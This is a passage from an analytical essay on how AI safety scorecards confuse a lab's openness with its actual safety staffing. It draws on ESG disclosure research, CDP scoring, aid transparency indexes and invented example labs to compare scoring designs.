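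AI21's score for Jurassic-2 rose from 25 to 75 in about half a year. The model hadn't changed, but outsiders knew far more about it. OpenAI could earn the same points for GPT-4, but its score rose only from 48 to 49. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

Some companies told the researchers that they took part in the FMTI because customers were asking for transparency, so the index was not the only cause of their disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues admit that it is hard to find out why companies change their behaviour, but they point to a 2022 study by Kogen of a similar ranking, which scores technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the ranking organization's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the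 ranking had clear influence. That makes it plausible that the FMTI also had some influence, at least on companies like AI21.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because nearly everything changed at once. Five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four new ones joined, averaging about 22. The nine companies that stayed fell from about 55 to 49, so the change in which companies were scored accounts for roughly 11 points of the 17-point fall.

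The other six points could reflect tougher questions, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, or companies that had become more secretive. Rescoring the 2024 answers by the 2025 standards would settle it, but nobody has done that. Some companies clearly did become more secretive, because they left out information they had given before, and tougher standards can't explain that. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 had said that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) but gave no figure for its new model.

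According to Stanford CRFM, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

Wan and colleagues found that scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts into reporting. To see whether the low-scoring companies that left their reports to the researchers were simply more secretive, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or terms of use, which the researchers would have found anyway. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others 3.5. The first group was somewhat more open, but this gap is much narrower than the twofold gap in total scores, so a good part of the difference in totals seems to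 come from the work of filling in the form. EleutherAI had complained in 2023 that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and the later evidence supports this complaint.

Over the three editions, disclosure credit has led some companies to disclose a lot of information, but they aren't the ones that matter most to anyone who wants to know about safety staffing. AI21 gained 41 points between 2023 and 2025 and Amazon gained 27, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ended about six points lower on average than they began. The tougher indicators may explain that drop, but even in 2024, when the indicators hadn't changed, those four gained only about seven points on average. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, and Stanford University (2025) presents their findings as showing an urgent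 need for policy intervention.

### Whether readers mistake openness for good conduct

Readers who see that a company scores high on openness may assume that it also behaves well. This seems to be untested for AI scorecards, but accounting researchers have studied a close equivalent for decades in companies that report on their environmental impact.

Cho, Guidry and colleagues (2012), in *Do actions speak louder than words?*, studied 92 US firms in environmentally sensitive industries. They compared each firm's environmental performance, as scored by the research company Trucost, with how much it disclosed, its environmental reputation, and whether it belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that are supposed to lead on sustainability. Firms that performed worse tended to disclose more and have better reputations, and they were more likely to be on the list. Greater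 disclosure was also associated with a better reputation and a place on the list. Being on the list seemed to improve a firm's reputation further.

According to *CSR*, a summary from ESSEC, the French business school where Charles Cho taught, the list's makers relied on companies' answers to questionnaires and on the companies' own reports. AI scorecards get much of their evidence in an uncomfortably similar way. Cho thought the list gave companies an incentive to communicate better but not to perform better. His co-author Amy Hageman went further in Kansas State University's *When it comes to greening a corporate reputation* (2012), arguing that disclosure may reduce a company's incentive to improve because it softens the damage from a poor record.

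The study compares firms at one time, so it doesn't show that any firm cut back its environmental efforts after it started disclosing, or that disclosure caused the good reputations. The university's summary says that the companies with the worst performance have the best reputations, which goes further than a negative correlation among 92 firms. The earlier study of first sustainability reports, which shares two authors with this study, found that publishing a first report brought no average gain in reputation. Still, if readers could easily tell disclosure from performance, it would be odd for the worse performers to have the better reputations.

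Perhaps the confusion would do little harm if open companies usually did behave better. In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) studied 191 firms from the five most polluting US industries. They scored how much each firm chose to disclose, using a checklist based on international reporting guidelines, and found that firms with better environmental performance disclosed more, as the unravelling argument predicts.

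Even so, Clarkson and colleagues saw patterns that fit the opposite theory, in which companies disclose to repair their image. According to a press release on the study, reproduced in Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, companies shamed into disclosing by bad press tend to offer "soft" information that is hard to verify. A statement that a lab "takes safety extremely seriously" would be soft, and so would a headcount that doesn't define who is counted, even though it is a number.

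The two results roughly cancel out when researchers pool the studies. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies. The average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from 0 on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

The individual studies behind the average differ by much more than chance would explain. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review, notes that inconsistent measures of performance are the usually suspected cause. But the meta-analysis found that the differences were not explained by the measures used, the country or the industry. Only the decade of the data had a detectable effect.

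Another possibility is that the best and worst companies both disclose a lot, the best to show their performance and the worst to explain it, while those in the middle disclose little. Two of the studies that Cho and colleagues review in the meta-analysis found this pattern, one among 363 US firms and the other among 533 listed Chinese firms. An ordinary correlation would miss it. If AI developers behave the same way, an unusually long safety report could come from one of the best developers or one of the worst.

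Professional company raters also seem to reward disclosure rather than performance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) found that ESG scores rise with the amount of voluntary disclosure but are unrelated to firms' compliance records or carbon emissions. Lopez-de-Silanes, McCahery and Pudschedl (2019) similarly concluded that firms with good ESG scores "are simply disclosing more information".

A reader shouldn't infer from an AI developer's openness that its safety team is large or small. A scorecard that adds openness and team size into one score encourages that inference.

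### How large the credit can be

An index that measures only openness can award any number of points for it, provided that readers know what the total means. The number of points for openness matters when a scorecard counts them toward a safety grade.

The scorecard for the three invented labs gave 5 points for publishing and 1 point for every 2 percentage points of safety share, so publishing was worth as much as 10 percentage points of share. For Lab A, which has 400 technical staff, that equals 40 extra safety researchers, and it has only eight. In those terms the credit looks far too large. Scorers could do the same conversion for any credit before they adopt it.

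A smaller credit can still persuade a lab to publish, depending on what the lab would get for silence. Suppose the scorers assume that a silent lab has a 3% share, the average for similar companies, and give it 1.5 points. Lab B has 6% and would earn 3 points by publishing, so it needs no extra credit. Lab A has 2%, worth 1 point, and will publish only for a credit above 0.5. Lab C has 0.75%, worth 0.375 points, and needs a credit above 1.125. The table shows the higher total for A and C, but both totals for B, since a well-staffed lab may have other reasons to keep quiet.

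| Credit for publishing | A | C | B, if it publishes | B, if it stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 (silent) | 1.5 (silent) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 (publishes) | 1.5 (silent) | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 (publishes) | 1.575 (publishes) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6 (publishes) | 5.375 (publishes) | 8 | 1.5 |

If B publishes, any credit above 0.5 puts the labs in the right order, even the 5-point credit, because every lab that publishes gets it. If B stays silent, any credit large enough to make A publish also puts A ahead of B. This would hold with other numbers too, because A publishes only if that earns it a higher score than silence, and a silent A would get the same score as B. As long as scorers treat all silent labs alike, they can't reward a poorly staffed lab enough to make it publish without ranking it above a well-staffed lab that stays silent.

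They can avoid this if they have other evidence about B, such as the 70 safety researchers whom outsiders could identify from papers and profiles. Those 70 are 3.5% of B's technical staff, which is worth 1.75 points even if B discloses nothing. A credit between 0.5 and 0.75 points now gets A to publish and still leaves B ahead. That is 10–15% of the points available for share, or as much as a lab would earn for 1 to 1.5 percentage points of staff.

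A disclosure credit of about that size is defensible in a safety grade if the lab defines the figure it publishes, gives its total staff, and reports the figure the same way each year. That credit won't persuade Lab C to publish a figure. A credit large enough to do so would raise Lab A's score above 2.1 points and put it ahead of Lab B again.

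## Scoring designs that keep openness and level apart

Scorers need to limit the size of a disclosure credit only if they add it to the points for safety investment. They could instead publish the two results side by side, as CDP did for several years. CDP is a nonprofit that asks companies to report on their environmental impact and scores their answers. Rolfe (2013), in *Scoring*, dates CDP's disclosure score to 2009 and its performance score to 2010.

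CDP gave each company a number and a letter. According to ADEC ESG's *4 Steps to Improving Your CDP Performance* (2021), a consultancy's guide, the number ran from 1 to 100 and measured how complete the company's response was. The letter ran from A to E and measured what the company had done to reduce its effect on the climate. Readers could therefore tell a company that had answered nearly every question but done very little (95 E) from one that had given a less complete response but done much more (60 A).

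Suppose scorers rate the three invented labs separately on openness and level. Lab A publishes that 8 of its 400 technical staff work on safety, so it gets "openness 5 of 5, level 8 researchers (2%)". Lab B has 120 safety researchers but publishes nothing, so it gets "openness 0 of 5, level unknown". Lab C has three safety researchers and also publishes nothing, so it gets the same entry as B. The scorers still can't tell B from C, but they no longer present B as a low investor or rank it below A.

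### From two scores to a ladder

In 2016, CDP replaced the pair of scores with a single letter for each company. CDP explains in *How we score companies is evolving* that it wanted an intuitive score that would let companies compare themselves with their peers and track their own progress. Its focus had also been shifting for years from how complete a response was to what the company did. CDP doesn't say that the pair of scores had misled anybody. The GHG Protocol, which sets standards for measuring emissions, warned that the change might be a significant challenge for businesses that had only just learned the old system.

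CDP's new letter grade shows which of four levels a company has reached. A company first discloses its current position, then shows that it is aware of its impact, then manages that impact, and finally adopts best practice. ADEC ESG's *CDP's 2016 Methodology* adds that a company has to qualify at one level before CDP scores it at the next. Disclosure is therefore required to reach the higher levels, and points for openness can't make up for weak performance there.

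Under an entry condition, Lab A would get no points for publishing its 2%. Publishing it would qualify the lab for a grade, and it would then earn 1 point out of 5 for its share of safety staff, on the same scale as before. Labs B and C would not qualify, and the scorers would list them as "not graded" rather than give them an F, which most readers would take for a judgement on their safety work.

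CDP justifies the order of its levels with the idea that a company has to measure something before it can manage it. This makes sense for emissions, since a manufacturer that has never measured them will struggle to cut them. But it doesn't justify requiring companies to publish, since they can measure without publishing. Lab B knows how many safety researchers it pays and may manage them very well without disclosing the number, yet a ladder has no level for such a company.

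A would also top the ranking with only 1 point out of 5, because no other lab qualifies. An entry condition works well when most companies want a grade badly enough to disclose, and poorly when the best-staffed ones stay out. In a later statement of its principles, CDP describes scoring as a way to get companies to measure and manage their impact by disclosing to CDP. The ladder suits that purpose, but the old pair of scores would be more useful to a reader who wants to know which of three labs has the most safety researchers.

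### Separate pillars in one index

The Access to Medicine Index, which ranks drug companies on their efforts to get medicines to people in poorer countries, used to score transparency and performance separately and then add the scores together. According to Pitts, one early edition gave commitment, transparency and performance 30% of the total each and innovation 10%. Yadav, who had advised the index, and Bare report that by 2014 performance had the largest weight, at 40%. The increase must have come by the previous edition, because the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2013 Methodology for the 2014 Access to Medicine Index* (2013) kept that edition's weights.

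A reader who looks up the separate pillar scores gets the same information as from CDP's old pair. A reader who looks only at the total can get the inversion back, depending on the weights. Suppose a scorecard for the three labs has only two pillars, each with a maximum of 5 points, and openness has a weight of *w*. Suppose also that the scorers somehow know B's true share, which is worth 3 points. Then

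A's total = 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*)

B's total = 0*w* + 3(1 − *w*)

A finishes ahead whenever *w* is greater than 2/7, about 29%. With equal weights, as transparency and performance had in the early edition, A beats B by 3 to 1.5. If performance counted for 40% of a larger index and the labs tied on everything else, B would finish ahead only if transparency counted for less than 16%.

In practice the scorers don't know B's share. If they enter zero for it, B's total is zero and A wins whatever the weights. If they leave it blank, they can't calculate a total for B. Splitting an index into pillars therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the scorers also leave some totals out.

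The AI Safety Index has a similar structure. One of its six domains, Information Sharing, mostly concerns openness, and one of that domain's ten indicators is whether a company engaged with the Future of Life Institute's survey. The summer 2026 scores and letter grades imply that averaging only the other five domains would leave the companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which finished 0.01 points apart, might swap places. But removing Information Sharing wouldn't remove the effect of openness, because reviewers also relied heavily on what companies had revealed when they graded the other five domains.

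The institute already separates openness from substance when it scores whistleblowing. It has one indicator for whether a company's policy is public, another for how good the policy is, and a third for the company's reporting culture and track record. It could treat safety staff the same way, with one indicator for whether the company publishes a defined headcount and another for the headcount itself.

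### Two aid indexes that disagree about Norway

Different publishers can also score openness and level in separate indexes, as they have for years in foreign aid. Publish What You Fund, a campaign group, runs the Aid Transparency Index, which rates aid organizations on what they publish about their projects, budgets and results. *Aid Transparency Index 2024* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) scored 50 organizations on 35 indicators.

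The Center for Global Development, a think tank, ranks countries on how much their policies help poorer ones. Its *Commitment to Development Index 2025* (2025) includes aid in a component called development finance, which covers both the amount and the quality of a country's giving.

| Donor | Rank for transparency, 2024 (of 50 organizations) | Rank for development finance, 2025 (of 38 countries) |
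| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | 39 | 3 |
| Denmark | 38 | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 45 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 9 |
| South Korea | 22 | 32 |

Norway ranks third for development finance, but its foreign ministry is in the bottom quarter for transparency. Part of the gap arises because the transparency ranking includes development banks and UN agencies, many of which rank ahead of Norway, but the ministry is still only 16th among the 26 national agencies. South Korea has the opposite profile, with a fairly transparent aid agency and a low rank for finance. A single index that averaged the two measures would put both countries somewhere in the middle and hide the most useful information about them, which is that each does much better on one measure than on the other.

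The two indexes are hard to compare directly because the transparency index rates agencies and the other rates countries. The United States ranks 25th for finance. For transparency, its Millennium Challenge Corporation ranked third and the State Department ranked 40th. The Department of Health and Human Services scored 34.8, in the "poor" category, according to Publish What You Fund's *US Brief* (2024). Whether the US resembles South Korea in this comparison therefore depends on which agency is chosen.

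The two indexes also overlap a little, because the Center for Global Development includes transparency among its measures of the quality of finance. Norway reached third place despite that measure.

The Center for Global Development can rank Norway's finance because it has official data on how much countries give. Those data include a ministry's total spending even if it does a poor job of publishing its project documents. There are no equivalent data for AI labs, so a separate index of safety investment would have a figure for Lab A and nothing for B and C, unless its makers counted the staff themselves.

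### The three labs under each design

| Design | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mixed score | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two published scores | Openness 5 of 5, level 8 researchers (2%) | Openness 0 of 5, level unknown | Openness 0 of 5, level unknown |
| Two equal pillars and a total, silence scored as zero | 5 and 1, total 3 | 0 and 0, total 0 | 0 and 0, total 0 |
| Separate indexes | First for openness; 8 researchers in the other index | Joint last for openness; missing from the other index | Joint last for openness; missing from the other index |
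| Disclosure as an entry condition | Graded, 1 of 5 | Not graded | Not graded |

Publishing two scores seems the best choice for safety staffing. It gives readers as much information as separate indexes do, without needing two organizations, and it still visibly rewards A for publishing. An entry condition is nearly as good, but it gives no credit for openness and makes A look like a winner. The row with pillars shows how easily a total can undo the separation. That scorecard draws on all the information in the row above, but its published total puts B last.

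Scorers who score openness and level separately should write "unknown" for an undisclosed level, not a dash or an empty cell. Many readers treat an empty cell as zero, and a spreadsheet may too.

### How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch handle it

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, takes a narrower approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The scores don't cover model reports, research papers or internal practice. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere came last with 8%.

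SaferAI's 2024 ratings covered all public documents. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope, partly because some companies publish much more than others, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. They also weren't sure whether an old paper reflects current practice. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for risks nobody has listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it.

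A criterion that the framework doesn't mention scores 0%. The researchers acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices might therefore score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They don't consider this unfair, because they think companies should document these practices publicly. This is a reasonable position for a rating of documents, but a staffing criterion scored this way would again give Lab B 0%.

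The scale used by Stelling and colleagues does mix openness and level in places, though. A framework gets 25% on a criterion if it gives limited information, and 75% if it gives substantial detail and implementation "appears thorough". A company can therefore raise its score by doing more or by describing its existing work in more detail. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI itself had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20%. G42's higher score could plausibly come from good advice on what to write down, and it doesn't show that G42 has more people working on safety.

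AI Lab Watch had a broader scope. Zach Stein-Perlman collected actions that companies could take to improve safety and public information on what they were doing, and weighted each category by its importance. He stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025. He had no inside information about preparations that companies kept secret. In a security category that asks companies to prepare to protect their models against the most capable attackers, he gave five of seven companies 0%. Some of the five may have had unpublished plans, particularly since companies have good reason not to describe their defences to attackers.

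SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference in Meta's scores to what each scorecard counts. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on how it will model risks and monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also credit research and model reports, where Google DeepMind does better, but none of these criteria measures how many safety researchers either company has.

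### Two tests for any scorecard

Readers can find out whether a score measures openness or level by asking two questions about it.

*Does raising a hidden level ever change the score?* If a company that publishes nothing could secretly triple its safety staff and keep the same score, the score doesn't measure how many safety staff a silent company has. Lab B's 0 on the mixed scorecard is one such score.

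A scorecard allows inversions if a company that discloses the size of its small safety team can outscore an otherwise identical company that has a larger team but keeps its size secret. This is fine if the score is for openness, but it is a serious fault if readers take it as a score for safety investment.

| Score | Does a hidden increase change it? | Can a low published figure beat a higher hidden one? |
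| --- | --- | --- |
| FMTI | No | Yes |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | No | Yes |
| AI Lab Watch | Only if outsiders find out | Yes |
| AI Safety Index | Only through visible work, such as papers | Possibly |
| "Level" in a pair of published scores | No, it stays "unknown" | No |
| Development finance in the Commitment to Development Index | Yes, through official data | Only in a close contest |

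The FMTI's answers are fine for an index of transparency. SaferAI's ratings are also defensible, as long as they are reported as ratings of frameworks rather than of safety. They don't measure how safe a company is, so they can't support a headline that ranks companies by safety.

The AI Safety Index is harder to test. Its reviewers choose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't change one answer and recalculate the score. If Anthropic tripled its safety staff, it would probably publish more research within a year or two, and reviewers would probably reward that. If a secretive company did the same, reviewers might see no sign of it. Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's safety teams slightly raised their grades, so a company that invests less in safety could outscore one that invests more. The Future of Life Institute could find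 out how much disclosure affects grades by asking its reviewers to grade the same evidence twice, once with a staffing answer and once without.

Scoring a lab's level as "unknown" also fails to register a hidden increase, as does any design based on public evidence. But "unknown" is accurate both before and after B triples its staff, when a score of zero would be wrong.

### What separation costs

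Two scores don't produce a ranking. If one lab gets "5 of 5, 8 researchers" and another gets "0 of 5, unknown", neither ranks above the other. Buyers who want to choose the better company and journalists who want to name it would have to decide how much openness matters to them or find more evidence. CDP already had a working pair of scores when it moved to a single letter, which suggests how strong the demand for one result can be.

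Stein-Perlman faced the same demand. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. His reply is reasonable, because far fewer people will read a table of detailed notes on seven companies than seven percentages, even though the notes are more accurate.

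The level column would also be nearly empty. If the Future of Life Institute had published one for summer 2026 from its survey answers alone, it would have shown "at least 10" for Z.ai and "unknown" for the other eight companies. Readers might find this useless, but it would show how little the public knows about safety staffing, which letter grades from C+ to F do not. Outside counts of named researchers could provide minimum figures for part of the column.

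Fewer journalists would probably cover a scorecard without an overall grade, because "Anthropic gets a C+" is an easier story than "Anthropic's safety headcount remains unknown". Nobody seems to have tested how much coverage a scorecard loses this way. Less coverage means less pressure on companies to disclose, so scoring openness and level separately could weaken one of the main arguments for having a scorecard.

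An index that measures only openness can still get attention. Publish What You Fund (2025) reports that ministers and presidents of development banks follow its Aid Transparency Index closely. The index also seems to affect what aid agencies publish. In 2024 Publish What You Fund gave each agency a provisional score with detailed feedback, and the average score rose by 6 points before the final assessment. Tilley and Jenkins show that data quality tends to slip between editions and recover when the next assessment starts, so agencies are open more because of the index than out of habit.

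Despite the attention the index drew, Publish What You Fund announced in March 2025 that it couldn't find the $300,000 it needed and would not run the 2026 edition. It later revived the index with paid accreditation, while still assessing major national donors that hadn't signed up. Taking money from the organizations it scores creates a conflict of interest, and Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* sets out the safeguards: every organization gets the same survey at the same time, with the same chances to respond, and independent reviewers may step in. The new edition, published in November 2026, ranked 33 organizations, down from 50.

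The three biggest donors all became less open, according to the index. Forster (2026), in *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise*, reports that Germany's score fell from 75.2 to 59.7 and the UK's from 82.9 to 69.0. The State Department, now the only US agency in the index, fell from 48.6 to 42.6. Most of the missing information concerned plans, such as future budgets and country strategies. Forster says outsiders can still see much of what these donors spent. An index that combined openness with generosity might have shown only a modest fall for each country, leaving readers unable to tell whether it had cut its aid or disclosed less about it.

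Two separate AI indexes would need two budgets. One organization publishing two scores from the same evidence would avoid most of the extra expense, which is another reason to prefer that design.

### Removing the choice to disclose

Every design so far leaves B's level unknown because B can choose not to publish it. Governments could require B to publish it, and two already regulate safety frameworks.

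California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Scorers can read these frameworks, but a company can describe its approach to risk at length without saying how many people carry it out.

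The penalty might even discourage companies from committing to specific numbers. If Lab B wrote in its framework that it would keep at least 100 safety researchers, and then let the team shrink to 80, it could be fined. If it promised only "a strong safety team", nobody could easily show that it had broken its word. Stelling and colleagues recognize that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. They are right about the purpose of frameworks, but a company's lawyers may still prefer the vaguer wording.

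The European Union comes closer to addressing safety resources. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. This is a requirement of adequacy in the terms used here, but it sets no minimum headcount, and reasonable people could disagree widely about what is appropriate for a given model.

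The audience is also different, because signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. If Lab B told the office about its 120 researchers, the regulator would know B's level, but every scorer would still have to print "unknown". Telling the office could make B safer, since officials can ask questions that a scorer can't, but it wouldn't help outsiders compare B with A.

Investors are another possible audience. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 require such a company to describe its workforce, including its total headcount, to the extent that this is material to its business. Accounting rules also require it to report its total spending on research and development. Neither requires separate figures for safety, so the company can choose whether to disclose how many safety researchers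 it has. If it does, outsiders can use the headcount in the filing to calculate their share of all employees, but not their share of technical staff.

A safety headcount in a securities filing would be more reliable than the same figure in a survey response. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing, so a company has a strong reason to count carefully and to define safety staff the same way each year. The same risk also gives it a reason to leave out any number it isn't required to disclose.

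None of these rules requires developers to publish their safety staffing. If a government required every frontier developer to publish its numbers of full-time equivalent safety researchers and total technical staff each year, under one definition, Lab B would come first on the original mixed scorecard with or without the 5 points for publishing. Every developer would earn those points, so they wouldn't affect the ranking, and they wouldn't encourage any disclosure beyond what the law already required. Scorers could drop them and grade the level of safety staffing, comparing developers of similarly capable models and listing the share of technical staff beside it.

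The figures would still need to be verified. To stop companies from relabelling engineers as safety staff, the rule would need to define safety staff strictly enough for an auditor to check, and to cover contractors and teams that do both safety and commercial work.

If the law required B to disclose the figure, B's reasons for withholding it would no longer excuse the omission. A scorer could then fairly mark B down for breaking the law while still listing its level as unknown.
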